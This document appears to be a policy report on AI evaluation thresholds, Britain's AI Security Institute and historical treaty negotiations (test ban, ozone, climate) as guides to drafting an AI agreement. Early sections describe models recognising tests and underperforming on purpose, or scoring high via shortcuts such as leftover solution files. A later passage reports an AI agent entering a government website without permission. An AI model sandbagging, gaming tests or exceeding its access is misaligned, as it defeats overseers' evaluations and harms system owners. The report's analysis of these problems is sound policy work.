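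Faults in the tests were common. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have found a way round the faults. But an error like this could weaken a dangerous model's result enough for it to pass, and the company would have no reason to report the error.

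Seah and colleagues also had some results that are encouraging for drafters. Different instructions, or the loss of a single software tool, made little difference to overall success. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. But this last finding does not hold on AISI's simulated network, where newer models kept improving with far larger budgets, so a token limit that is high enough for one test may be much too low for another.

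In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement and five open questions. Its members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results and should include estimates of uncertainty, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not settled how much evaluators should disclose, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. NIST, the American standards agency, announced the same list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The United States therefore accepted the general principles, although it had stayed out of the previous two joint tests.

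The Network's July guidance is more detailed, but it leaves out tests of agents, such as "The Last Ones", and the interpretation of results, on which any threshold depends. NAAIMES says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and its members plan to focus on them next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members have also begun to answer some of February's questions separately. Canada's institute, for example, argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as sensitive cyber datasets. For a network-attack test, that exception might cover much of what a foreign government would want to check.

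### Models that recognise a test

A threshold also depends on a model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently if something in the test material suggests that it is being tested. It might then perform a dangerous task less well than it could, or follow its rules more carefully than it would with a real user. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers are still looking for a way to measure this.

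If a model held back every time, more attempts would not help, because 93 attempts would give a precise estimate of a score that was too low. The 95% interval measures only random variation between attempts, so it leaves out this kind of error. Models can also score too high by finding a shortcut, such as a solution file that the testers forgot to delete. An agreement could require testers to look for both problems and report what they found, but it could not sensibly require them to certify that neither had occurred.

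### A duty to test and report

Governments could do without a fixed score. They could oblige developers to permit tests and make sure that the results reach someone who can act on them:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must give an independent evaluator access to the version it intends to release, with safeguards on and off. The evaluator must report every attempt, the test conditions and the uncertainty of the results to the developer's government. The developer must explain in writing how it has responded.

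AISI's April results would already have been useful under this clause. Mythos Preview took over a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, which showed that it could do so, though not how reliably. A minister could have asked Anthropic what it planned to do about that without waiting for another 83 attempts. The evaluator could also use a harder test the following year without reopening the agreement.

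The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already provides a legal model for part of this. As NAAIMES notes, the code requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which means the results should be sound on their own terms, apply outside the test and be repeatable. These requirements concern the quality of the evidence, so a developer could meet them with any score.

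OpenAI has made at least one important safety decision without relying on a single score. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that test results and expert assessments led the company to conclude it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI could act on that judgement because it was applying its own safety framework to its own model. A government that wanted to stop a foreign company would find "cannot rule out" a harder standard to defend, because almost any capable model might meet it.

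Defenders of thresholds have a serious objection to relying on reports. A developer could permit every test, publish an alarming result, write an explanation and release the model the next day. Its government might accept the explanation because the company was important to the economy. A threshold agreed in advance would be harder to ignore, and it could work even if it was somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits do. But measuring a model's capabilities, unlike measuring a car's speed, requires testers to decide how hard to try to draw them out.

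A low threshold with a modest consequence would answer part of the objection. Governments could agree that a single completed attack in ten attempts triggers more tests and a notice to other governments. One genuine success proves that a model can complete the attack, whatever its true success rate, and a false alarm would waste little more than some computing time. Both versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have triggered the extra tests. But the agreement should never treat a model as safe because it failed all ten attempts, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would do so about 35% of the time.

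Current methods can support this kind of trigger, along with duties to permit tests and report the results, but not yet an international rule that delays or bans a release when a model exceeds a set success rate. AISI could write much of a good reporting clause, including the list of settings that evaluators must record and the checks for faulty tests. But most of the bargaining would be over what "independent" and "access" mean, and ministers would have to negotiate that.

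## Whether expertise led to drafting power in earlier negotiations

Diplomats have negotiated before about things that only specialists could measure. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) set out the best-known theory of when governments let such specialists shape policy. He called them an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Its members share values, an account of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with the problem. AI testers in different countries may be forming such a community, though they still have to settle how to test agents.

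Haas argued that leaders who don't understand a problem can't easily tell what their country's interests are, so they ask experts. They are more likely to ask after a crisis, when their usual responses have stopped working. The experts explain the problem's causes, suggest policies and point out where governments might agree. Some take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where they can influence policy for years. Leaders they convince may then persuade other governments.

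Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts disagree, politics tends to settle the matter. He also thought that the distribution of power among states strongly limits what expert networks can achieve. In the same issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who planned the post-war economy for Britain and the United States, and found that their agreement mattered only in areas away from the main political fights. Haas's contributors drew on two views of why leaders listen to experts. Leaders may defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, or they may take only the advice that helps them do what they already wanted.

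The theory is about how governments come to want something, and it doesn't address who drafts the agreement. Scientists might change a government's mind without writing any of the text, or they might draft an annex that ministers don't read. Finding out whether expertise brings drafting authority requires looking at who had the expertise in a given negotiation, who wrote the text, what happened to the experts' work and what decided the outcome.

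### Sweden and the nuclear test ban

For decades, governments that opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that nobody could police it, because a state might test underground and pass the tremor off as an earthquake. The partial ban of 1963 therefore did not cover underground tests. The United States insisted on inspectors, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them. In 1966 Sweden tried to get past this disagreement by inviting scientists from Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy to compare detection methods, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid*.

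Ten years later, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed, to work out how countries could work together to detect underground explosions. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks by a campaigner who reported on them from Geneva, attributes its creation to a group of non-nuclear and non-aligned states that wanted to answer the claim that a ban was impossible to verify. Swedes chaired the expert group throughout its life. The second, Ola Dahlman of Sweden's defence research institute, served from the early 1980s until the treaty was finished in 1996 (Asan Institute).

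The group ran three large trials. In 1984, seismic stations in several dozen countries took basic measurements of tremors and exchanged the results over the network that weather services use. In 1991, the stations sent whole recordings to four experimental data centres, in Stockholm, Washington, Moscow and Canberra, whose analysts tried to work out what had happened and where. The third trial began in 1995 and ran continuously, with a prototype international data centre near Washington. By then the experts had a working model of a monitoring system, with records of its faults, and the diplomats had been negotiating for only a year. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) presents the group's work as the conceptual development of the treaty's verification system.

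Peter Marshall, a British seismologist at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, did the most to turn this work into treaty language. He had belonged to the group since 1976, and in the negotiations he coordinated work on the monitoring system, which would also listen for explosions under water and in the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. His experts gave the delegations six options for the network, with estimates of what each could detect at three sizes of explosion. The delegations chose to design for an explosion equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT. Some worried that this would permit smaller tests, but Marshall explained that the figure was for planning the network and did not affect what the treaty banned.

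Johnson thinks Marshall succeeded partly because he told delegations openly what each technical choice would mean for policy. This made delegations with few scientists of their own more confident about what they were deciding. The finished treaty lists 321 stations by location. Experts had shaped most of that list, but governments interfered where they felt exposed. In January 1996 Russia asked for more stations near the main test sites, and China objected. The Americans settled the matter by moving one planned station from California to Nevada, nearer their own test site, and another in Kazakhstan closer to the Chinese border.

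Sweden also took part in the politics, tabling complete draft treaties in 1977, 1983, 1991 and 1993. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) attributes the country's reputation in disarmament to skilled diplomats and political ambition as well as technical competence. Sweden should have had drafting authority if technical standing could ever give it to a state.

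Expertise did not bring drafting power when the final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took shape. After formal talks opened in 1994, delegations worked from a "rolling text", a heavily bracketed compilation of everyone's proposals. By the start of 1995, the experts had lengthened it with detailed alternatives for monitoring and inspections, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. In February 1996 Iran and Australia each tabled a complete draft. Neither draft replaced the rolling text, but the two showed where a compromise might lie.

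Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador, had taken the chair of the negotiating committee on 23 January, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1996). On 28 May he tabled a clean draft of his own. Delegations worked on his draft from then on, although nobody formally decided to drop the rolling text. He took the hardest questions to a group of 16 states. Johnson lists its members as the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel, Pakistan and eight others, which included Canada, Egypt and Mexico but not Sweden.

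The delegations fought hardest over which countries would have to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Sweden's 1993 draft had required 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear powers. Russia, China and Britain insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan as well. Their pressure led Ramaker to include in his May draft a formula that the British delegation championed but nobody had formally proposed. The treaty would take effect once each of the 37 states due to host a main seismic station or a radiation laboratory had ratified it.

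Scientists had chosen those sites to cover the globe, but diplomats were now using the list to decide which countries could hold up the treaty. India denounced the tactic and on 26 June withdrew its stations from the monitoring system. Johnson writes that the British scientists who had spent years persuading countries to take part were among those who most regretted the formula. She quotes a senior European diplomat who called the resulting article "Britain's Revenge". British officials should remember the episode if they ever want to attach political conditions to the International Network, because diplomats can quickly lose the trust that their government's scientists have earned.

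Ramaker then switched to a list of 44 states with nuclear reactors, which still included India. Besides objecting to the list, India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it would not give up its own options until they did. Better seismology could not have met that demand. Ramaker told the conference in August that his draft was at "the very limits of what could be negotiated", according to the UN Information Service's *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). But he had reopened it a few days earlier to include a deal between the United States and China on how many votes an inspection would need. Non-aligned countries that asked for changes of their own had been told that negotiations were closed.

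The conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block it from adopting the treaty. India also blocked the committee's report, although the report did not contain the treaty's text. Belgium then had the treaty issued as an ordinary conference document, and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Twenty years later, eight of the 44 states had not ratified it, including the United States, China and India, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty has never entered into force.

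The monitoring network that the experts helped build works even though the rest of the treaty failed. When North Korea tested a small nuclear device in 2006, 20 stations detected it although the network was only 60 per cent complete, as the head of the monitoring organisation wrote in a preface to Johnson's book. But Sweden and the other experts had little say over the clause that caused the treaty to fail.

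### Britain and the ozone hole

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported in *Nature* that the ozone layer over their base at Halley Bay had become about a third thinner in spring than in earlier decades. The layer shields living things from ultraviolet light. They suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were responsible. American satellite data soon confirmed the thinning. The discovery was directly relevant to a negotiation already under way.

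Two months earlier, governments meeting in Vienna had adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. At the last moment, the United States and its allies had added a resolution calling for a binding protocol by 1987. Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped to pass the resolution despite opposition from European industry, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay based on the book of the same name by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator.

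Britain opposed the American proposal for a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. Benedick describes the British, French and Italian governments as the main opponents of deep cuts within the European Community, and as close to their chemical companies. ICI made CFCs in Britain. The Community offered to cap CFC production capacity, which would have cost European manufacturers little because they had capacity to spare. The Antarctic Survey's paper did not change the British position. This is consistent with Haas's theory, which requires leaders to feel uncertain about what they want, because British ministers were fairly sure that they wanted to protect an industry.

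Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). An Austrian diplomat, Winfried Lang, chaired the working group that prepared it, and UNEP recorded that chemical and aerosol industry associations and American environmental campaigners attended. UNEP's director, the Egyptian microbiologist Mostafa Tolba, joined the talks in April 1987 and pressed the main delegations to compromise. His staff and the working group then revised the draft to reflect informal consultations in June and July (UNEP, 1987). Delegates in Montreal worked from the seventh revised version.

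The negotiators gave the final wording to a drafting committee with a Canadian chair. Its members were Argentina, Australia, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to the official record (UNEP, 1987). So Britain helped write the protocol, but through a government that had resisted strong controls. Its diplomats were much more directly involved in the drafting than the scientists at Halley Bay.

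The American delegation had more influence than any other. An American trade official recalled in an ADST interview that he was his country's chief negotiator for the article that set the limits and defined how to measure them. The Americans could also threaten trade restrictions, because members of Congress were proposing to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs. In September 1987 the delegates agreed to cut consumption of the main CFCs by half by 1999. That was roughly midway between a freeze and the American proposal, which suggests that they reached it by bargaining.

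Scientists had a more modest influence on the protocol. In April 1987 modellers from several countries met in Würzburg and compared their forecasts of ozone loss. They found that controlling only the two most common CFCs would not be enough, which helped the case for a longer list of chemicals. Scientists could not yet say what had caused the ozone hole, and the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* notes that some still blamed natural changes in the atmosphere. Benedick maintained that the hole had little influence on the negotiations because its cause was uncertain. Karen Litfin disagreed in her 1994 history *Ozone Discourses*, arguing that the hole had made everyone more willing to act before the proof was complete, even though negotiators left it off the agenda. Both could be right, since an alarming discovery may affect what ministers will accept without appearing in any draft.

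Proof came just after the signing. American aircraft had flown into the ozone hole that August and September, and their measurements linked it to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. Within days DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised to stop making them, and ICI also came to accept a phase-out. British government scientists recommended cuts of at least 85 per cent. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, who had trained as a chemist, raised the subject in a speech to the Royal Society in September, and in March 1989 she hosted an international conference in London to win support for a stronger protocol.

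In June 1990 Britain hosted the formal meeting that strengthened the Montreal Protocol. Delegates from nearly 100 countries agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and to set up a fund to help poorer countries replace them. The fund mattered most to India, whose environment minister had clashed with the richer governments earlier in the week. She eventually promised to recommend that India join, a day after China made a similar announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

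Britain had gone from resisting the controls to leading the campaign for them, but it still did not write them alone. UNEP's *Report of the First Session* explains that a legal drafting group had sorted the proposals into two texts before the conference. One held amendments that each country would have to ratify. The other held "adjustments", which could tighten limits on chemicals the Montreal Protocol already covered. This faster procedure was one of the few places where diplomats had planned for the science to change. A two-thirds vote could make an adjustment binding on every party.

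It is hard to say which of Haas's two views explains why Britain changed its mind. Between 1985 and 1990 the evidence became much stronger, but the chemical companies also found that they could sell substitutes. Ministers may have deferred to the scientists, or they may have waited until agreeing with them would cost little money. The British discovery took about three years to change British policy, and by then the Montreal Protocol had already been signed.

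### Britain and the climate convention

Britain was in a better position when governments began to address climate change. John Houghton, who ran the Met Office, the national weather service, chaired the science working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) from its start in 1988. In its first report, in 1990, the group told governments that human activity was increasing the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and would warm the planet. It calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent.

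Governments then took over from the scientists. Many expected UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization, which had set up the IPCC, to run the negotiations as well. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2009), developing countries objected because they thought a process built around science would not address their concerns about economic growth. In December 1990, the General Assembly created a separate negotiating committee open to every member. More than 140 states took part, and they finished the negotiations in under 17 months.

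The negotiators argued most about emissions from rich countries. The European Community had agreed to return its carbon dioxide emissions to the 1990 level by 2000 and wanted others to promise the same. The United States refused any binding target. President George H. W. Bush had not said whether he would attend the Rio summit in June 1992, where leaders were due to sign the climate convention. The Europeans did not want an agreement without the largest emitter.

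Daniel Bodansky, an American lawyer, traced the drafting in a 1993 commentary in the *Yale Journal of International Law*. In the spring of 1992 the committee's French chair, Jean Ripert, produced a compromise text to replace a heavily bracketed draft, but the sentence on emissions remained unsettled. In late April Michael Howard, who had been Britain's environment secretary for about two weeks, flew to Washington and worked out wording with the Americans. The committee included that wording, with small changes, in the convention it adopted on 9 May.

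The wording, in the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate* (1992), splits the target across two paragraphs. The first recognises that it would help if emissions returned to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade, without naming a baseline year. The second requires rich countries to report on their policies and expected emissions, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". A European minister could therefore tell voters that the convention had set a target for 2000, while an American official could correctly reply that his country had promised to report and had stated an aim. Bush signed the convention in Rio, and the Senate consented to ratification that October.

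This is the only one of the three cases in which Britain clearly helped to draft the decisive sentence. Howard was useful because Britain belonged to the European Community and was on good terms with Washington. He could tell the Americans what the Europeans would tolerate, and bring back a text that the Europeans knew the White House would sign. He did not need Houghton's knowledge of the atmosphere to do that, and a minister from a country with the same two relationships but no climate scientists might have done it equally well. The Americans also got most of what they wanted, which suggests that a British broker may not produce strong wording.

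Houghton's group did affect other parts of the convention. Governments set the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. The IPCC had taught them to think in terms of concentrations in the atmosphere, but they left "dangerous" undefined because defining it meant deciding how much harm to accept and who would pay to avoid it. They also promised to publish national inventories of their emissions using comparable methods. IPCC experts later wrote the inventory guidelines that governments still rely on to judge one another's figures.

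### When the experts' work entered the text

Experts shaped the agreements most where governments needed a way to measure something but had little preference about the method. Few ministers had a view on the right number of seismic stations in the southern hemisphere, or on how to estimate methane from rice fields. As soon as a technical choice exposed a government's own test site or cost its companies money, diplomats took over the decision. British experts had a similar experience with the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method.

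Preparation helped a great deal. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* (2013), Dahlman stresses that scientists had supported the test ban for many years before negotiations began. By then the seismologists had worked on the problem for 17 years, and people from many of the delegations had run the trials together. A diplomat who doubted a claim about detection could ask an expert from his own country who had taken part in them. Houghton's panel gave climate negotiators some of the same confidence in only two years, by having scientists from many countries write its report and governments approve the summary line by line.

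Governments could waste their own experts' work or build on it. The British Antarctic Survey published its discovery while ministers were protecting ICI. Marshall helped build a monitoring system, but his own delegation then used the system's list of stations against India. Sweden's government backed its scientists for 20 years, but that was not enough because it lacked the means to sway the nuclear powers.

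In each negotiation, someone with influence beyond expertise had to turn knowledge into wording that others would accept. Ramaker had the chair, Tolba had a secretariat, and the Americans could threaten to close a market in 1987 and to stay away from Rio in 1992. Young called such advantages entrepreneurial and structural leadership, and Tallberg found them in the chairs of negotiations. As chair in 2027, Britain can combine expertise and procedural power more easily than Sweden could.

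Agreement among experts could not settle conflicts over who should give something up. India would not accept permanent limits on its nuclear options while others kept their weapons. But on ozone, India and China both moved towards joining once richer countries offered money. An AI agreement may need a similar offer to states that would have to accept limits on their industries, and finance ministries would have to design that offer.

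Three cases cannot show how often expertise turns into influence over a text, especially since all three are famous and ended with a text. A fair count would include negotiations that collapsed and those in which governments never consulted the experts, but fewer histories of these exist. The wider research has the same weakness. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most studies of Haas's idea dealt narrowly with groups of scientists and looked at single cases. The three cases are more useful for showing how expert influence can fail than for predicting whether Britain's will fail.

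Unlike these experts, AISI also studies private products, which their makers can withhold. Farman and Dahlman could not lose access to their subjects in this way, because anyone with the right instrument could measure ozone above Halley Bay, and an underground explosion sends waves through the earth whether or not the country responsible agrees. The atmosphere and the earth's crust also change slowly enough for a 20-year programme of trials, whereas an AI test may be out of date before a second laboratory has repeated it.

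AISI's status as a national body matters less than whether others can check its findings. The British Antarctic Survey was a national body too, and others accepted its discovery because they could check it. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an expert community in one country, the United States, did much to create the shared international understanding behind nuclear arms control. Its members disagreed on a good deal, too. But the American experts had a superpower to carry their ideas to Moscow. Britain has to rely more on other countries running their own tests and reaching the same results.

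The International Network is AI's closest equivalent to the seismologists' group, and its joint tests resemble the early trials. But the seismologists had two advantages. The disarmament conference had appointed them, so their reports went straight to the governments that would negotiate. Soviet and American scientists also sat in the group together from the beginning, through some of the worst years of the Cold War. China was not among the network's founding members. If Chinese testers don't help design the joint tests, China's diplomats will have little reason to trust a technical annex based on the results.

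## What Britain has persuaded other states to adopt

China has already signed a British-led text on AI, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. AISI has become much larger and better known since then. If expertise gives Britain the authority to draft international agreements, other governments should have adopted more British wording as AISI grew, including at meetings that Britain did not host.

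The table lists the main texts behind Britain's claim, with an American one for comparison. None of them is legally binding.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who accepted it | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain as host, in talks with its guests | 28 countries and the European Union | Study the risks of frontier AI together |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 and February 2026 | Independent scientists, with AISI as secretariat | About 30 countries nominated advisers | Nothing |
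| International Network's testing guidance, July 2026 | The network's members, with Britain coordinating | The same ten members | Nothing, since it is advice to testers |
| Partnership with Canada, May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Both governments | Both governments | Share information and work on compatible standards |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | The United States as G20 president | All G20 members | Avoid creating new AI regulators |

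### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain chose the subject of the Bletchley summit. Its officials circulated a paper in advance on frontier AI's capabilities and possible dangers, according to Mewies and Jackson in *The AI Safety Summit*. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, led the preparations with Jonathan Black, a former summit sherpa. The summit opened with the Bletchley Declaration, so British officials must have settled its wording with their guests beforehand. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they promised to support shared research on the risks. Each government remained free to choose its own policies.

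AISI cannot be the reason for this success, because Sunak had announced the institute only six days earlier. The taskforce that preceded it gave Britain some credibility, but the invitation and the diplomacy probably mattered more. Sixteen of the G20's 21 members signed, including the United States, China and India. Burnham therefore starts with a text that most of his guests in Manchester have already accepted, though it was easy to accept because it required so little of them.

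On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test frontier models before and after release. Britain published the agreement as a chair's statement. China supported the declaration but not the agreement on testing.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. AISI was well suited to help with this. But France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025 and had other priorities. The summit's statement was about making AI inclusive and sustainable and contained no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but Britain and the United States refused.

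The British government said the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The complaint was fair, coming from a country that had spent 15 months building a testing institute, but it also showed that Britain had failed to get its main concern into the text. Britain had less influence over the wording than it had at Bletchley because another country was hosting, even though it now knew far more about frontier models.

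The American government had also changed by then. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a wider move that year from safety towards innovation and competition. France might have struggled to get agreement on thresholds even if it had wanted them. Still, AISI's expertise did not make up for the loss of the chair or the change of government in Washington.

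Britain's refusal in Paris may also make it harder to persuade other governments in 2027 to sign a text they did not write. An article on the Armenian site mitk.am in September 2026 described Britain as inclined to stay out of the same AI agreements as the United States. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Burnham's team wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements now would alienate the White House. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in United Nations work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the European Union would push Britain aside if they could.

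### The scientific report

At Bletchley, governments also backed a regular report on what scientists know about advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and about 100 experts write it. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated people to advise the writers. AISI provides the secretariat, which organises the work and helps the writers deal with reviewers' comments.

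Secretariats can greatly influence a text, as Arthur Dunkel's did in the world trade talks. AISI has less influence over the AI report, because Bengio and the writers control the content and do not recommend policies. Governments are also less involved in it than in the climate panel's reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. This makes the AI report quicker to produce, but no government has committed itself to the findings. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition after backing the first.

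The report is still useful to a British negotiator, who can cite Bengio's experts instead of asking other delegations to trust AISI. The first edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. If delegations arrive in Manchester already thinking in those categories, AISI will have acted as an intellectual leader in Young's sense, though it will share the credit with scientists from many other countries.

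### The network and the bilateral partnerships

The United States chaired the International Network when it launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, when the members also removed "safety" from its name. They had promised guidance on testing for July 2026 and finished it on time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the members met in Seoul that month, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and that it showed them its new Engineering Playbook for evaluators.

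The guidance is the best evidence that AISI's expertise can produce a text others accept. Britain got it without hosting a summit, and the network's members include the American government's testers. But the guidance is advice that specialists agreed on for other specialists, and it leaves out the subjects an obligation would most need to cover. The network is also much narrower than the G20. Eight of its ten members also belong to the G20, but the G20 members outside the network include China, India, Brazil and Russia. Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union.

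Canada has worked more closely with AISI than most states have. The two countries announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, and their institutes made a further agreement around the G7 summit in Alberta in June 2025. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) gives the terms of the October 2026 renewal. The governments will work on "interoperable standards", share more information and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. Sensitive reports may go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes the United States.

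Both governments acknowledge that AISI's testing expertise is Britain's main contribution to this partnership. But interoperable standards only require that each country can recognise the other's, so Canada has not agreed to adopt British ones. The partnership also did not win Canada's support for Britain's political plans. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called his own meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Norwegian and Finnish call.

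Australia is in a similar position. It signed a partnership with Britain on cyber security and critical technology in January 2022, almost two years before AISI existed, so the institute has added to an already close relationship. Australia also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, and it had its own reason to worry. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the Australian prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website for Medicare statistics without permission in June.

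### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham gave the fullest account yet of the Manchester Compact on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons' select committees. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails, set out by 10 Downing Street:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
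- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A government could accept all four of these aims without changing a law. Burnham has not said how quickly a developer must report an incident, who appoints the experts or what happens if they find a serious problem. AISI could help most with reporting and independent checks, because it knows what a useful record of a test contains.

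Human control is much harder to turn into a standard. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the letter that Burnham read to the committee, according to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They doubt current safety techniques, and if they are right, nobody can yet write a test that a developer could pass to prove that people will stay in control. Burnham put human control at the top of his list of guardrails, although it is the one his experts know least how to implement.

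AISI's letter gave him evidence that the matter was urgent. The institute's directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. AISI had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

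AISI's contribution to the guardrails themselves is less clear. Politico's account of the rushed weekend before the hearing, which enikos.gr relayed, describes several other influences on Burnham. Ministers, intelligence officials, King Charles, Carney and the French president had all impressed on him how powerful AI was. One source said a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had convinced him that the danger was serious. Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, said that before Burnham took office the government had discussed making AI the centre of its G20 presidency.

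AI companies had been proposing similar measures. In November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham spoke to him on 28 November, two days before the hearing. The overlap does not prove that Burnham borrowed from Amodei, since these ideas were already common, and Burnham left out Amodei's measures to manage the pace of development. But a prime minister could have written much the same list without having a testing institute.

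### The standards due before Miami

AISI's own contribution should be easier to identify in the standards it is due to publish before the Miami summit in December. Downing Street has promised "details on new international standards for discussion", which could mean anything from a finished text to a list of topics.

The best clue is the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage it, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as guidance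 on problems that arise during training and evaluation.

This focus fits Burnham's fear of AI that builds its successors, because a test just before release would come too late to catch a dangerous model that its developer was already using internally. It also covers the part of the companies' work that AISI's staff see least. AISI will need the developers' help to write these standards, which gives the developers a good deal of influence over them.

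Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, told Politico that fully formed standards would take years. The International Organization for Standardization, through which national standards bodies agree many technical rules, usually takes about three years to produce a standard. The Miami summit comes only about two weeks after Burnham's evidence and less than three months after his speech at the United Nations. Whatever AISI publishes before Miami will probably be an outline that other governments can amend, though most of them will bring less than that.

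The two-stage plan that Politico reported would begin with standards of this kind and leave a formal agreement for later. This makes diplomatic sense, since AISI can start work before the United States and China agree. But companies would largely police themselves in the first stage, and ministers created the institute in 2023 so that developers would not assess their own work. If the second stage never came, Britain would have organised internationally the kind of self-policing it set out to replace. The independent experts in Burnham's third guardrail could prevent that if the companies gave them access.

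British officials do not seem to have settled on which countries have to agree. One senior figure told Politico that Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing", a group of countries that would act without waiting for the rest. That would differ from a G20 agreement, because the G20 works by consensus. A Labour MP called the approach a mess and complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

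Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. But the United States is not expected to hold a separate session on technology in Miami, where the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate after Trump invited Russia. British officials plan to raise the four guardrails in private conversations there.

### What the United States got the G20 to accept

The American G20 presidency has already produced an AI text, the Carolina Principles, which the United States proposed. Every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed them on 2 September 2026 at a meeting of ministers in North Carolina. The principles ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators, and consider what is lost by delaying useful products, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Howard Lutnick, the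 American commerce secretary, said getting everyone to agree had been an "enormous amount of work".

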